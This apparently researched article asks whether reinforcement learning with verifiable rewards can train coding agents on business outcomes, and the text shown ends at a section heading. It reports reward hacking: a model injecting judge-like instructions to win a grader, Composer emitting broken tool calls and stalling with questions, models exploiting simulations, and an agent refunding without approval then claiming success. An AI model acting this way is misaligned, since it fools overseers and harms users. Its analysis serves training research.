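# Can reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards train coding agents on business outcomes?

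## How reinforcement learning trains a coding agent

A coding agent is a large language model with access to a programmer's tools. It takes a request in plain words, searches a code repository (the shared folder that holds a program's files and their change history), edits files, runs commands and submits a change. Commercial examples include GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin.

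The model inside a coding agent first learns from a large amount of text and code, and is then trained further to work on tasks. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, groups the methods for this further training by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, a second model trained on people's preferences scores its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task and earns a reward if the attempt passes an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name RLVR and applied the method to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check that the model followed them.

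Software suits this kind of training because programmers already write automatic checks. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Either can serve as a verifier, which is anything that turns an attempt into a reward. A second language model that judges the attempt can also serve as one.

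A company that pays for a coding agent cares about business outcomes, such as whether the new code later causes an outage, needs expensive maintenance, drives a customer away or brings in money. A passed test is only a measurable proxy for these outcomes.

### One task, from the issue to the reward

A hypothetical company sells monthly subscriptions. Its repository contains an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request. According to the issue, customers who upgrade mid-month pay full price for both plans, but they should pay only for the days they use each plan.

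To train an agent on this issue, developers need the issue's text, a snapshot of the repository, a working environment that contains everything the program depends on, and the commands that run its tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes how tasks in SWE-bench, a collection that much of this research uses, package these together. Many issues don't yield good tasks. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They discarded, among other tasks, those whose tests gave different results across 50 runs of the same code.

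An attempt begins with a copy of the snapshot in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't do harm outside it. The model receives the issue and writes its first action, such as a search for the word "upgrade". The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, the model writes its next action, and so on. Golubev and colleagues' agent could use ordinary shell commands, search utilities, a command that replaces a range of lines in a file, and a command that submits the work. On the billing issue, it might open the file that computes invoices and rewrite the function that adds up the charges so that it counts the remaining days. It might then run the tests, find one failing because of a rounding error, fix the error and submit. The result is a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

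A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, including every model output, tool call and tool result. Researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule that picks the next action based on everything in the trajectory so far.

After the agent submits its patch, the training system runs the validation tests on the patched code. The attempt earns 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. A score for the finished attempt as a whole is called an outcome reward. A patch that is one character away from working earns the same 0 as a patch that deletes an essential module.

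### From eight results to a changed model

A single 1 or 0 is hard to interpret, since an easy task yields plenty of 1s whatever the model does. The training system therefore has the model attempt the same task several times. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Golubev and colleagues used ten attempts per task, and Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used eight in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*.

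A widely used way of learning from such a group is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group instead. Each attempt receives an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than the average attempt in its group:

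A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Here R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. If three of eight attempts at the billing issue pass, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. A passing attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's number.

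The update then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the three passing attempts more likely in their contexts and those of the five failing attempts less likely. GRPO clips the effect once a token's probability has moved beyond a set range, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model. Only tokens the model generated count toward the update; Li and colleagues mask out the text that the sandbox returned. The updated model then attempts new tasks. Attempts are called on-policy data when they come from the same version of the model that the update changes. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

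The formula gives a rare success a large influence on training. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets only −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the task, although the attempts may have differed a great deal in quality. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation when training its own coding model, because in a group of equally correct attempts the division magnifies trivial differences in behaviour (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Without the division, the billing attempts would get +0.625 and −0.375.

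This training makes models better at passing tests. Golubev and colleagues began with an open model that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 manually verified tasks. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts raised its score to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Commercial models have since scored well above 70%.

Developers of coding agents may reward more than passed tests. Cursor scores an attempt on correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and subtracts for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. None of these rewards or penalties depends on what the code does once customers rely on it.

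Giving every token in an attempt the same number is crude. Twenty steps spent in the wrong file get +1.29 if the attempt passes, and a correct diagnosis gets −0.77 if a mistake in the last edit makes the attempt fail. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment, and it becomes harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a SWE-bench set-up in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

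One remedy is a process reward, which scores a step within the attempt. *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. These scores usually come from a second model, since no test suite can grade the decision to open a particular file.

### The signals that follow a change

In the billing example, two of the three passing patches charge correctly for the month of the upgrade but set the next month's price from the public price list, which drops any discount the customer had. The tests miss this fault because they include customers with discounts and customers who upgrade, but no discounted customer who upgrades. The third passing patch keeps the discount, yet all three get the same +1.29.

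Suppose the company adopts one of the faulty patches. The wrong charge appears on the first full invoice after an upgrade, about a month later. By then the change has already left a trail of other signals, and more will follow. In order, with rough delays:

| Signal | How soon it arrives | What it costs to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Seconds to minutes | Machine time |
| Tests | Minutes, sometimes hours | Machine time, plus the work of writing tests and building an environment |
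| Code review | Minutes to days | A programmer's attention |
| Merging | At the end of review | Next to nothing, since the repository records it |
| Survival of the code | Weeks to months | Repeated analysis of the repository's history |
| Incidents | Minutes to years | Monitoring, and an investigation to find the cause |
| Cost and revenue | A month to several years | Accounts, and an estimate of what would have happened without the change |

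Compiling does little to show that a patch is correct. The faulty patch compiles, because a wrong price is still a number. Li and colleagues call such a signal weak feedback. It is reliable, but it checks a condition that is necessary for success, not sufficient. Correct code must compile, but a model can also make code compile by deleting something the program needs. A model that learns to earn its reward this way, without doing the work the reward stands for, is reward hacking.

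Tests check much more of a program's behaviour, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and even a large number of them can miss an error. In November 2015 the British mobile operator EE made calls and texts to its customer service line free for customers travelling in Europe. A contractor had placed 695 test calls and sent 417 test texts beforehand and found no errors. The telecoms regulator Ofcom reported in its *Notification of contravention of General Condition 11* (2017) that a mistake in the charging algorithm still led EE to overcharge 7,674 people.

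In code review, another programmer reads the change, usually as a pull request, which is a proposal to add a patch to the shared code. A good reviewer might ask about discounts, but reviewers read mainly the lines that changed, and the billing patch's problem is a missing line. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that on public GitHub projects, the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over half early in its observation period to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. Over the same period, the median time to merge agents' pull requests rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

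Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code, so the outcome reduces the reviewer's opinion to a yes or a no. Of the 33,596 pull requests from five agents in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging, and the rest were still open. Rejections are hard to interpret because some don't reflect anyone's judgment. Among 480 rejected performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 37% were closed within a day without any human comment, and the agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that merging did not reliably reflect code quality.

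The code's later history can show that a merge was hasty. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, and half of those fixes came in the first week. For the billing change, a 30-day window would end at about the time the first wrong invoices went out.

Survival analysis measures a later outcome, how long merged lines stay unchanged. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the code from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. Among the lines that were modified, the median time to modification was about 40 days. That is a long delay for a training signal. The signal is also ambiguous, because programmers rewrite sound code to add features, while a faulty line that nobody looks at stays in place indefinitely.

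Findings about how long code survives can depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 ways. Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of the comparisons when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Anyone who based a reward on survival would first have to choose between these methods, and that choice would affect what the model learned as much as the code itself would.

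Incidents are failures in live use. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, defines the usual measures, including the change fail rate (the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production) and the time it takes to recover from a failed deployment. These are rates over many deployments, so they are better suited to assessing a team than a single patch. They might also miss the billing fault entirely, because the servers stay up and the invoices go out on time. The company finds out when a customer checks the bill closely.

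An older fault at EE came to light the same way. In 2008 the company, then trading as T-Mobile, asked the firm that relayed its roaming records to remove the British dialling code from calls to short numbers, including 150, the customer service line. EE's billing system then treated these as calls to the United States. Nobody overpaid until July 2014, because the European and American rates were the same. That month EE cut the European rate to 19 pence a minute and raised the American one to 120. EE learned of the error from a customer's complaint in January 2015 and had completely stopped it by that July. Ofcom found that EE had overcharged at least 32,145 customers a total of about £245,700. It is not obvious whether to blame the 2008 instruction, which was harmless for six years, or the 2014 tariff, which set the prices EE intended.

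Cost and revenue come closest to what the company wants, but they can mislead in both size and direction. For the first month the billing fault counts as extra income, so a reward based on revenue would be higher for the patch that overcharges than for the one that keeps the discount. Refunds, support calls and cancelled subscriptions come later. In EE's case the largest cost came in January 2017, when Ofcom fined it £2.7 million for the two errors, about eleven times what customers had overpaid. Part of the fine reflected what EE did after it knew about the errors, which no programmer or agent could have influenced through the code. EE had not preserved the detailed call records or warned customers, and it had not meant to repay most of those affected by the older fault until the regulator started asking.

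GRPO needs a reward soon after each attempt, and several attempts at the same task to compare. The subscription company deploys one patch to one set of customers, and learns that something is wrong a month later or not at all. People disagree about whether RLVR can nonetheless train coding agents on business outcomes. One position is that better automatic checks will make this possible, because a fast proxy that tracks the outcome closely enough can replace it in training. Another is that agents should learn from their users, whose acceptances, corrections and complaints are more closely tied to the business than test results are. The sceptical position is that business outcomes arrive too late, and have too many causes besides the agent's code, for a model to learn much from them, whatever algorithm turns them into a reward.

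## The case for better automatic checks

Supporters of better checks would blame the overcharging on weak tests. A stronger check would use a copy of the billing system to simulate two months of billing for invented customers, then compare the invoices with the correct ones. It could find the lost discount in minutes, and a model trained against it could learn to keep the discount.

A simulated copy of a company also allows the repeated attempts that GRPO compares. It can start from the same records eight times without sending a real customer a wrong bill. Supporters add that a company can turn any requirement it can state into a check, and that models trained on such checks also get better at other work.

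Speed is one of the easiest requirements to state and measure. Postgres, a widely used database system, picks a plan for every query, including the order in which to combine tables, and a bad plan wastes computing time that the company pays for. In *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, Bansal (2026) trained a small language model to suggest plans, with a reward based on measured running time. In Bansal's illustration, Postgres's own plan takes 118 milliseconds. A suggestion that takes 74 milliseconds gets +0.47, one that takes 96 gets +0.21, and one that takes 163 gets −0.32. These rewards match the natural logarithm of the default time divided by the new time, so a plan as fast as Postgres's gets zero. Nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible, and the reward is close to the business outcome itself, since the company saves money whenever the query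 runs faster.

### Reading the reward from business records

Microsoft's ThinkingBox bases its reward on the records an agent leaves behind. Its agents operate business software for booking, payment and support. They aren't coding agents, but their reward is closer to a business outcome than a software test usually is.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the method using the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. A second language model plays the guest and gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. The agent looks up and changes records through a fixed set of tools. When the conversation ends, the system compares the whole database with a hidden copy of the correct final state, in which the booking includes the request and the ticket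 is closed with the right resolution. The agent can take its steps in any order, but it fails if it tells the guest that everything is done without changing the booking, or if it makes an extra change alongside the right one.

Some requirements leave no trace in a database. The agent should tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room, and it could do so in many different words. Here a language model answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues write the full reward as a product:

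V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if one required condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0.

Li, Ko and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, with GRPO. Before training, they had the model try each candidate task several times. They kept the tasks that it probably solved between 8% and 90% of the time, because a group of eight identical results provides no training signal for GRPO. This left 187 tasks, none of which were in the 507-task test set. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 18 tasks, on 24 H100 graphics processors. Fifty steps therefore needed at least 7,200 graded attempts, none of which a person had to grade.

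The researchers then ran the model 20 times on every test task. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the training release, gives the results before and after:

| Result on the 507 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved in at least one attempt | 453 | 446 |

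The largest change is in consistency, which matters to a business that handles the same request every day. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller that it had finished. After training, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20.

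However, the model did not learn to solve more kinds of task. The number of tasks it solved at least once fell slightly, and it still solved only 107 of the 507 in every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model, solved 241 in all 20 attempts.

Because the same model took the same test before and after training, the gain is good evidence that the training worked. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning, because Li, Ko and colleagues don't report a run in which they trained the model only to imitate its own successful attempts at the 187 tasks. That method nearly doubled the score of Golubev and colleagues' coding model.

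It is also unclear how far the result extends. PyTorchKR notes that the researchers announced the test as different in kind from the training tasks. In their repository's documentation, they claimed only that the skill transferred to new tasks in the same kinds of workflow. The training tasks are not public. The test tasks are also tidier than real work. Each has exactly one correct final state, and the simulated customers never change their minds or misremember a date.

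A coding agent could learn from a similar check. The training system would run the patched billing code on invented customers and compare the resulting records with the correct ones. The check would catch the lost discount only if one of those customers had a discount and upgraded mid-month.

### Proving that code meets a specification

A program verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets a specification for every possible input, so nobody has to think of that customer. For the billing system, the specification might require that, for every customer and every upgrade date, next month's price equals the new plan's list price minus the customer's discount. The faulty patch can't meet that requirement, whichever customers the tests include.

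In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used program verifiers as a source of reward. One of their examples is a function that searches a list for an item and returns its position. The specification requires the position to be within the list or just past its end. If it is within the list, the item there must be the one sought, and in either case no earlier item may match. The model writes the code and adds annotations that help the verifier, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The verifier splits the proof into separate facts to establish, called obligations, and reports any it could not prove.

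A plain pass or fail would waste this report, and on a difficult program every attempt might fail. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

Ω = Σ(w × r) / Σw

Here r is the share of obligations of one kind that the attempt meets, and w is the weight of that kind. When the model writes both code and proof, obligations about the program's result have a weight of 1, and those about safety, such as never reading past the end of a list, have a weight of 0.5. Suppose a specification contains two obligations about the result and four about safety, and an attempt meets one about the result and all four about safety. Its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0.

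The model could also cheat by weakening the specification until almost any program meets it, or by adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. An audit checks for both. A complete proof that uses neither trick earns a bonus of 2. Altering the specification forfeits the bonus and subtracts 1 from the reward, while adding an unproved assumption subtracts 3. As a result, a partial proof without these tricks scores higher than a complete proof that uses one.

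Ma and colleagues tested the method on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They measured how often a model with 35 billion parameters could write code and a proof that the verifier accepted, on programs that they had kept out of training:

| Training | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
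| Reinforcement learning, partial credit and audit | 93.5% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same environment, settings and number of steps, so the 22.5-point difference isolates the effect of the reward. This is the best-controlled evidence that models learn more from a more informative check. The absolute figures may be a little high, because the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint on the held-out programs. Both reinforcement learning runs also used a second model that specialised in finishing proofs. Without it, the partial-credit run reached 88.7%.

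Proof is harder to apply to a large existing system. In another experiment, the model had to fix issues in real Python projects and also prove a program correct. The share of held-out issues it fixed, according to the projects' hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the verifier checked a separate program that models the behaviour the issue calls for, not the fix itself. The fix earned its own reward from tests during training, so the gain can't be credited to proof alone. When the researchers removed the proof-finishing model, the number of issues fixed showed no statistically clear upward trend.

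### Judging web pages and whole repositories

Nobody has a formal specification for a pleasant checkout page. The code may run without errors even though a menu covers the price or a button does nothing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's open Qwen language models, describes a judge for such pages.

The judge first collects information about the page and draws up a checklist from the request. A planning model then writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. Software carries out these actions in a live browser, recording the screen and any changes to the page after each one. Finally, a judging model uses frames from the recording and the source code to score the page against the checklist. The team has the planner write all the actions in advance because an agent that chose them one at a time would cost more,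 and its mistakes would compound.

The team compared this browser judge, as a reward for reinforcement learning, with two static judges that score a page without interacting with it. Models trained against the static judges learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores more than it improved the pages. Models trained against the browser judge did better on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

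The team's best-known figure for the browser judge, a rise from 78 to 84 on a human-graded benchmark, came from a different method. A model made four attempts at each task, the judge chose among them, and the model learned to imitate the chosen ones. The result suggests that the judge picks good examples, but there was no comparison group of examples chosen another way, so we can't tell how much the judge contributed.

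A judge's agreement with people also depends on what it is asked to do. The Qwen team used a judge that reads screenshots and code to rank eight models, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's. But in head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. GRPO learns from comparisons between attempts at the same task, so a judge can rank models well and still give poor rewards.

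For larger jobs, such as building a whole repository from a written description, the Qwen team uses an agent as the evaluator. No fixed set of tests can cover such a job, because the description leaves most of the details open. The evaluator checks the finished code against the description over several rounds. Models trained on examples selected by the evaluator were better than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Like the figure of 84, this result is evidence about selecting examples, and it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained over thousands of attempts to satisfy the evaluator.

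*Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the data company Scale AI trained to answer questions about contracts for a law firm. A language model judged the answers. The trained model learned to end an answer with a line that looked like part of the judge's own instructions and declared the question unanswerable, and the judge often accepted it. After 300 training steps, the model scored 90% with this judge but 32% with a judge that resisted the trick. GPT-4.1, which had never been trained against the judge, scored 65% with the first judge and 64% with the second.

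Supporters can answer that Chan and colleagues found the weakness and repaired it. Their best model then scored 83.6%, compared with 79.6% for the best model without the special training. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the check. The Qwen team does this for ordinary software tests as well, by filtering out faulty tasks and watching for agents that look up the answer. This ongoing work weakens the claim that checks are cheap, even though each extra run costs little.

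### Whether the skills carry over

Several results suggest that a model learns more than how to pass the particular checks in its training. If it learned only that, a company would need a new set of checks for every kind of work. After Ma and colleagues trained their model on Dafny, its success rate at writing verified Rust code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, even though Rust uses a different verifier and was not part of the training. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) argues that realistic training environments help. It describes reinforcement learning in a simulated computer parts company, where the agent handles customer support and experts in the field write the evaluations.

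Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reports transfer between less similar tasks. It trained a Qwen model on office work with documents, spreadsheets and web research. The model improved on software-engineering benchmarks even though none of the training tasks involved coding. A plausible explanation is that both kinds of work require planning and careful use of tools. All of these tests still measure improvement by benchmark scores, so they show only that skills transfer from one set of checks to another.

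Cognition, the company behind Devin, offers evidence that the method still has room to grow. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Further reinforcement learning raised its scores on four sets of programming and command-line tasks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
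|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Cognition's reward includes a cost that customers bear:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost in dollars, and λ sets how heavily that cost counts at a given level of effort. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $2 would receive a reward of 0.8, and one that cost $5 would receive 0.5. The cost of running an agent is a business outcome, though a small one, and the training system can record it as soon as the attempt ends.

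The comparison with Kimi K3 holds the starting model fixed, so it isolates the combined effect of Cognition's changes but not the effect of each one. Cognition introduced a new way of training several effort levels together, tripled the number of training environments, and used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find and fix weak verifiers. The scores also don't measure what happens after release, since a patch can succeed on a benchmark even if the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it.

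A company could also measure its agents on its own work. Suppose the subscription company's agents completed without help 20% of the tasks staff gave them in March and 40% of those in October.

Such figures would be more relevant to the business than a benchmark score, because staff need the tasks done. But they would be much less useful for judging the training. Between March and October, the company might have switched to a newer model, and its tools and programmers' habits might also have changed. Programmers who learn what an agent does well will give it more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agent stays the same. The doubling would be consistent with the case for better checks, but it wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, let alone from any particular reward.

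### Stating the requirement

Each of these checks began with a person who knew the right result. Chan and colleagues' other project, which trained a model to write database queries for an insurance company, relied on 506 examples written by experts. For the contract work, practising lawyers wrote or verified about 4,000 questions and answers. Ma and colleagues always gave their model the specification and did not let the model change it. For the tasks based on real Python projects, the median specification was 117 lines long.

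Even experts can state a requirement that doesn't capture what they mean. The usual reward for a database query compares its result with that of a reference query. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that two queries can return the same result and mean different things. Suppose a manager asks on 1 April for the customers who upgraded in March. A query for upgrades in the previous 31 days gives the right answer that day but the wrong one the next day. Zhu and colleagues had experts verify the training examples and changed the reward to account for such cases, and their model exceeded the human score of about 93% on a standard test. Their result supports the case for better checks, and it also shows how much the improvement depended on people who understood the questions.

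Supporters concede this. In *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, Jaloza (2026) writes for Microsoft that agents improve through evaluation criteria that experts in the field keep refining. *The Verification Horizon* goes further, arguing that people often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that violates it, and that such results are hard to predict. This is one reason the Qwen team also trains on users' reactions. At the subscription company, anyone in the billing department would have agreed that customers should keep a discount when they upgrade, but nobody had written this down, and the first person to state it was a customer who had received the wrong invoice.

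## The case for learning from people who use the agent

People who want the reward to come from deployment would collect it when a user sees what the agent got wrong. A sandbox can copy the subscription company's repository, billing system and customer accounts, but not the programmer who reads the patch, remembers the customers with discounts and tells the agent to try again.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for training agents on grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. They object to human prejudgement, in which an expert scores the action before anyone knows its consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted, while prejudgement would come from an expert who only reads the recipe. An agent that learns only from the expert can't get far past the expert's understanding,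 because a good idea that the expert underrates earns a low score.

Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include cost, error rates, productivity, profit and sales, so they would accept business outcomes as rewards. They also accept people's reactions, as long as those people are reporting what happened to them.

A reward based on a single quantity could go badly wrong, since revenue alone would favour the billing patch that overcharges. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines many signals into one reward, depending on what the user wants. Users would then say how satisfied they are, and their answers would adjust the network. At the subscription company, the reward might start with revenue and give more weight to refunds and complaints once a manager objected to the overcharging. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton sketch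 this idea but report no experiment. The evidence comes from makers of coding tools, who can watch millions of programmers accept, correct and reject a model's work.

### Accepting a suggestion

Cursor first learned from its users through Tab, a feature that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab's model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

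They explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when it is likely to be wrong. Cursor's reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

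The update rests on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and E is an average over many requests. The update makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Tab's reward has a fixed reference point, the zero for showing nothing, so the model can learn from one programmer's response to one suggestion, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts to compare.

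The equation holds only for on-policy data, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and see how programmers respond before updating again. One cycle took an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

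Acceptance is still a proxy, and a model can raise it without becoming more useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub realised this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. A later model raised that figure by 20%.

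A programmer who corrects a suggestion gives more information than one who only rejects it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections at Tencent Cloud. When the model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what the programmer types between them and saves the result when the programmer moves on. A second language model cuts this text down to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request, and further checks remove bad examples. The completion model learns to produce the remaining text directly. Its acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, the improvement carried over to external users, and results kept improving with more data.

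Dong and colleagues' method uses imitation, with no reward, but it supports the view that a model can learn things from programmers' everyday work that it can't learn from a fixed dataset. The method's weakness is that it assumes the code a programmer leaves behind is right, when programmers often move on before running it.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains Composer, a model for a full coding agent, mainly in simulated sessions, and then uses a second kind of training that it calls real-time RL. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the reason is that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. A model that played the programmer would introduce its own errors.

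Programmers' requests also leave much more for the agent to work out than the tasks in public benchmarks do. In a private benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median request was 390 characters long and led to 181 changed lines. In the public benchmarks that Cursor compared, median descriptions ran from 1,185 to 3,055 characters. The median fix in two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, changed only 7 to 10 lines.

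Another drawback of simulation is that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Each cycle of real-time RL begins with billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how the programmers respond, and Cursor converts their responses into rewards and uses them to update the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint on its benchmarks to catch anything that has become much worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that the model needs very large batches to make progress.

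Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These are the most direct measurements available of whether learning from users pleases them. An A/B test rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the kind of work programmers were doing. But the gains in the first two measures are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels, the number of users, or how long an edit had to last to count. Users typically respond to Composer's edits within an hour, so the rewards in a five-hour cycle can reflect only what happens in the first hours after an edit.

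Cursor has no plan to drop simulated training. Cassano calls real-time RL inefficient, because each update needs a huge batch and many processors sit idle while the responses come in. His fellow guest Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the computing company Fireworks, compares real-time RL to the cherry on top of a cake. He points out that the model gets only one attempt at a real user's request, while in simulation it can make 16 or even 128, and that a bad attempt spoils the user's experience. The model also has to be good before real-time RL can start, since people who stop using a bad agent no longer give feedback on it.

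### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also exploited flaws in this reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model wrote an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

Tab's simplified reward shows why a broken call could score better than a real attempt. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt would get an average reward of 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.05, while a broken call would get zero. Tab gives zero for showing nothing on purpose, to keep bad suggestions off the screen, but the zero in Composer was an accident of how Cursor cleaned its data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

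The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, and on the billing issue the best first step might have been to ask whether customers keep their discounts when they upgrade. But the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function, and the share then stabilized.

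Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in deployment but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users who need their work done will complain. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it produces a better model by definition. The argument depends entirely on that condition, which the reward in the second case did not meet. Users' reactions did not correct the problem on their own, and Cursor found it by watching a chart of editing rates.

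### Users who switch models or leave

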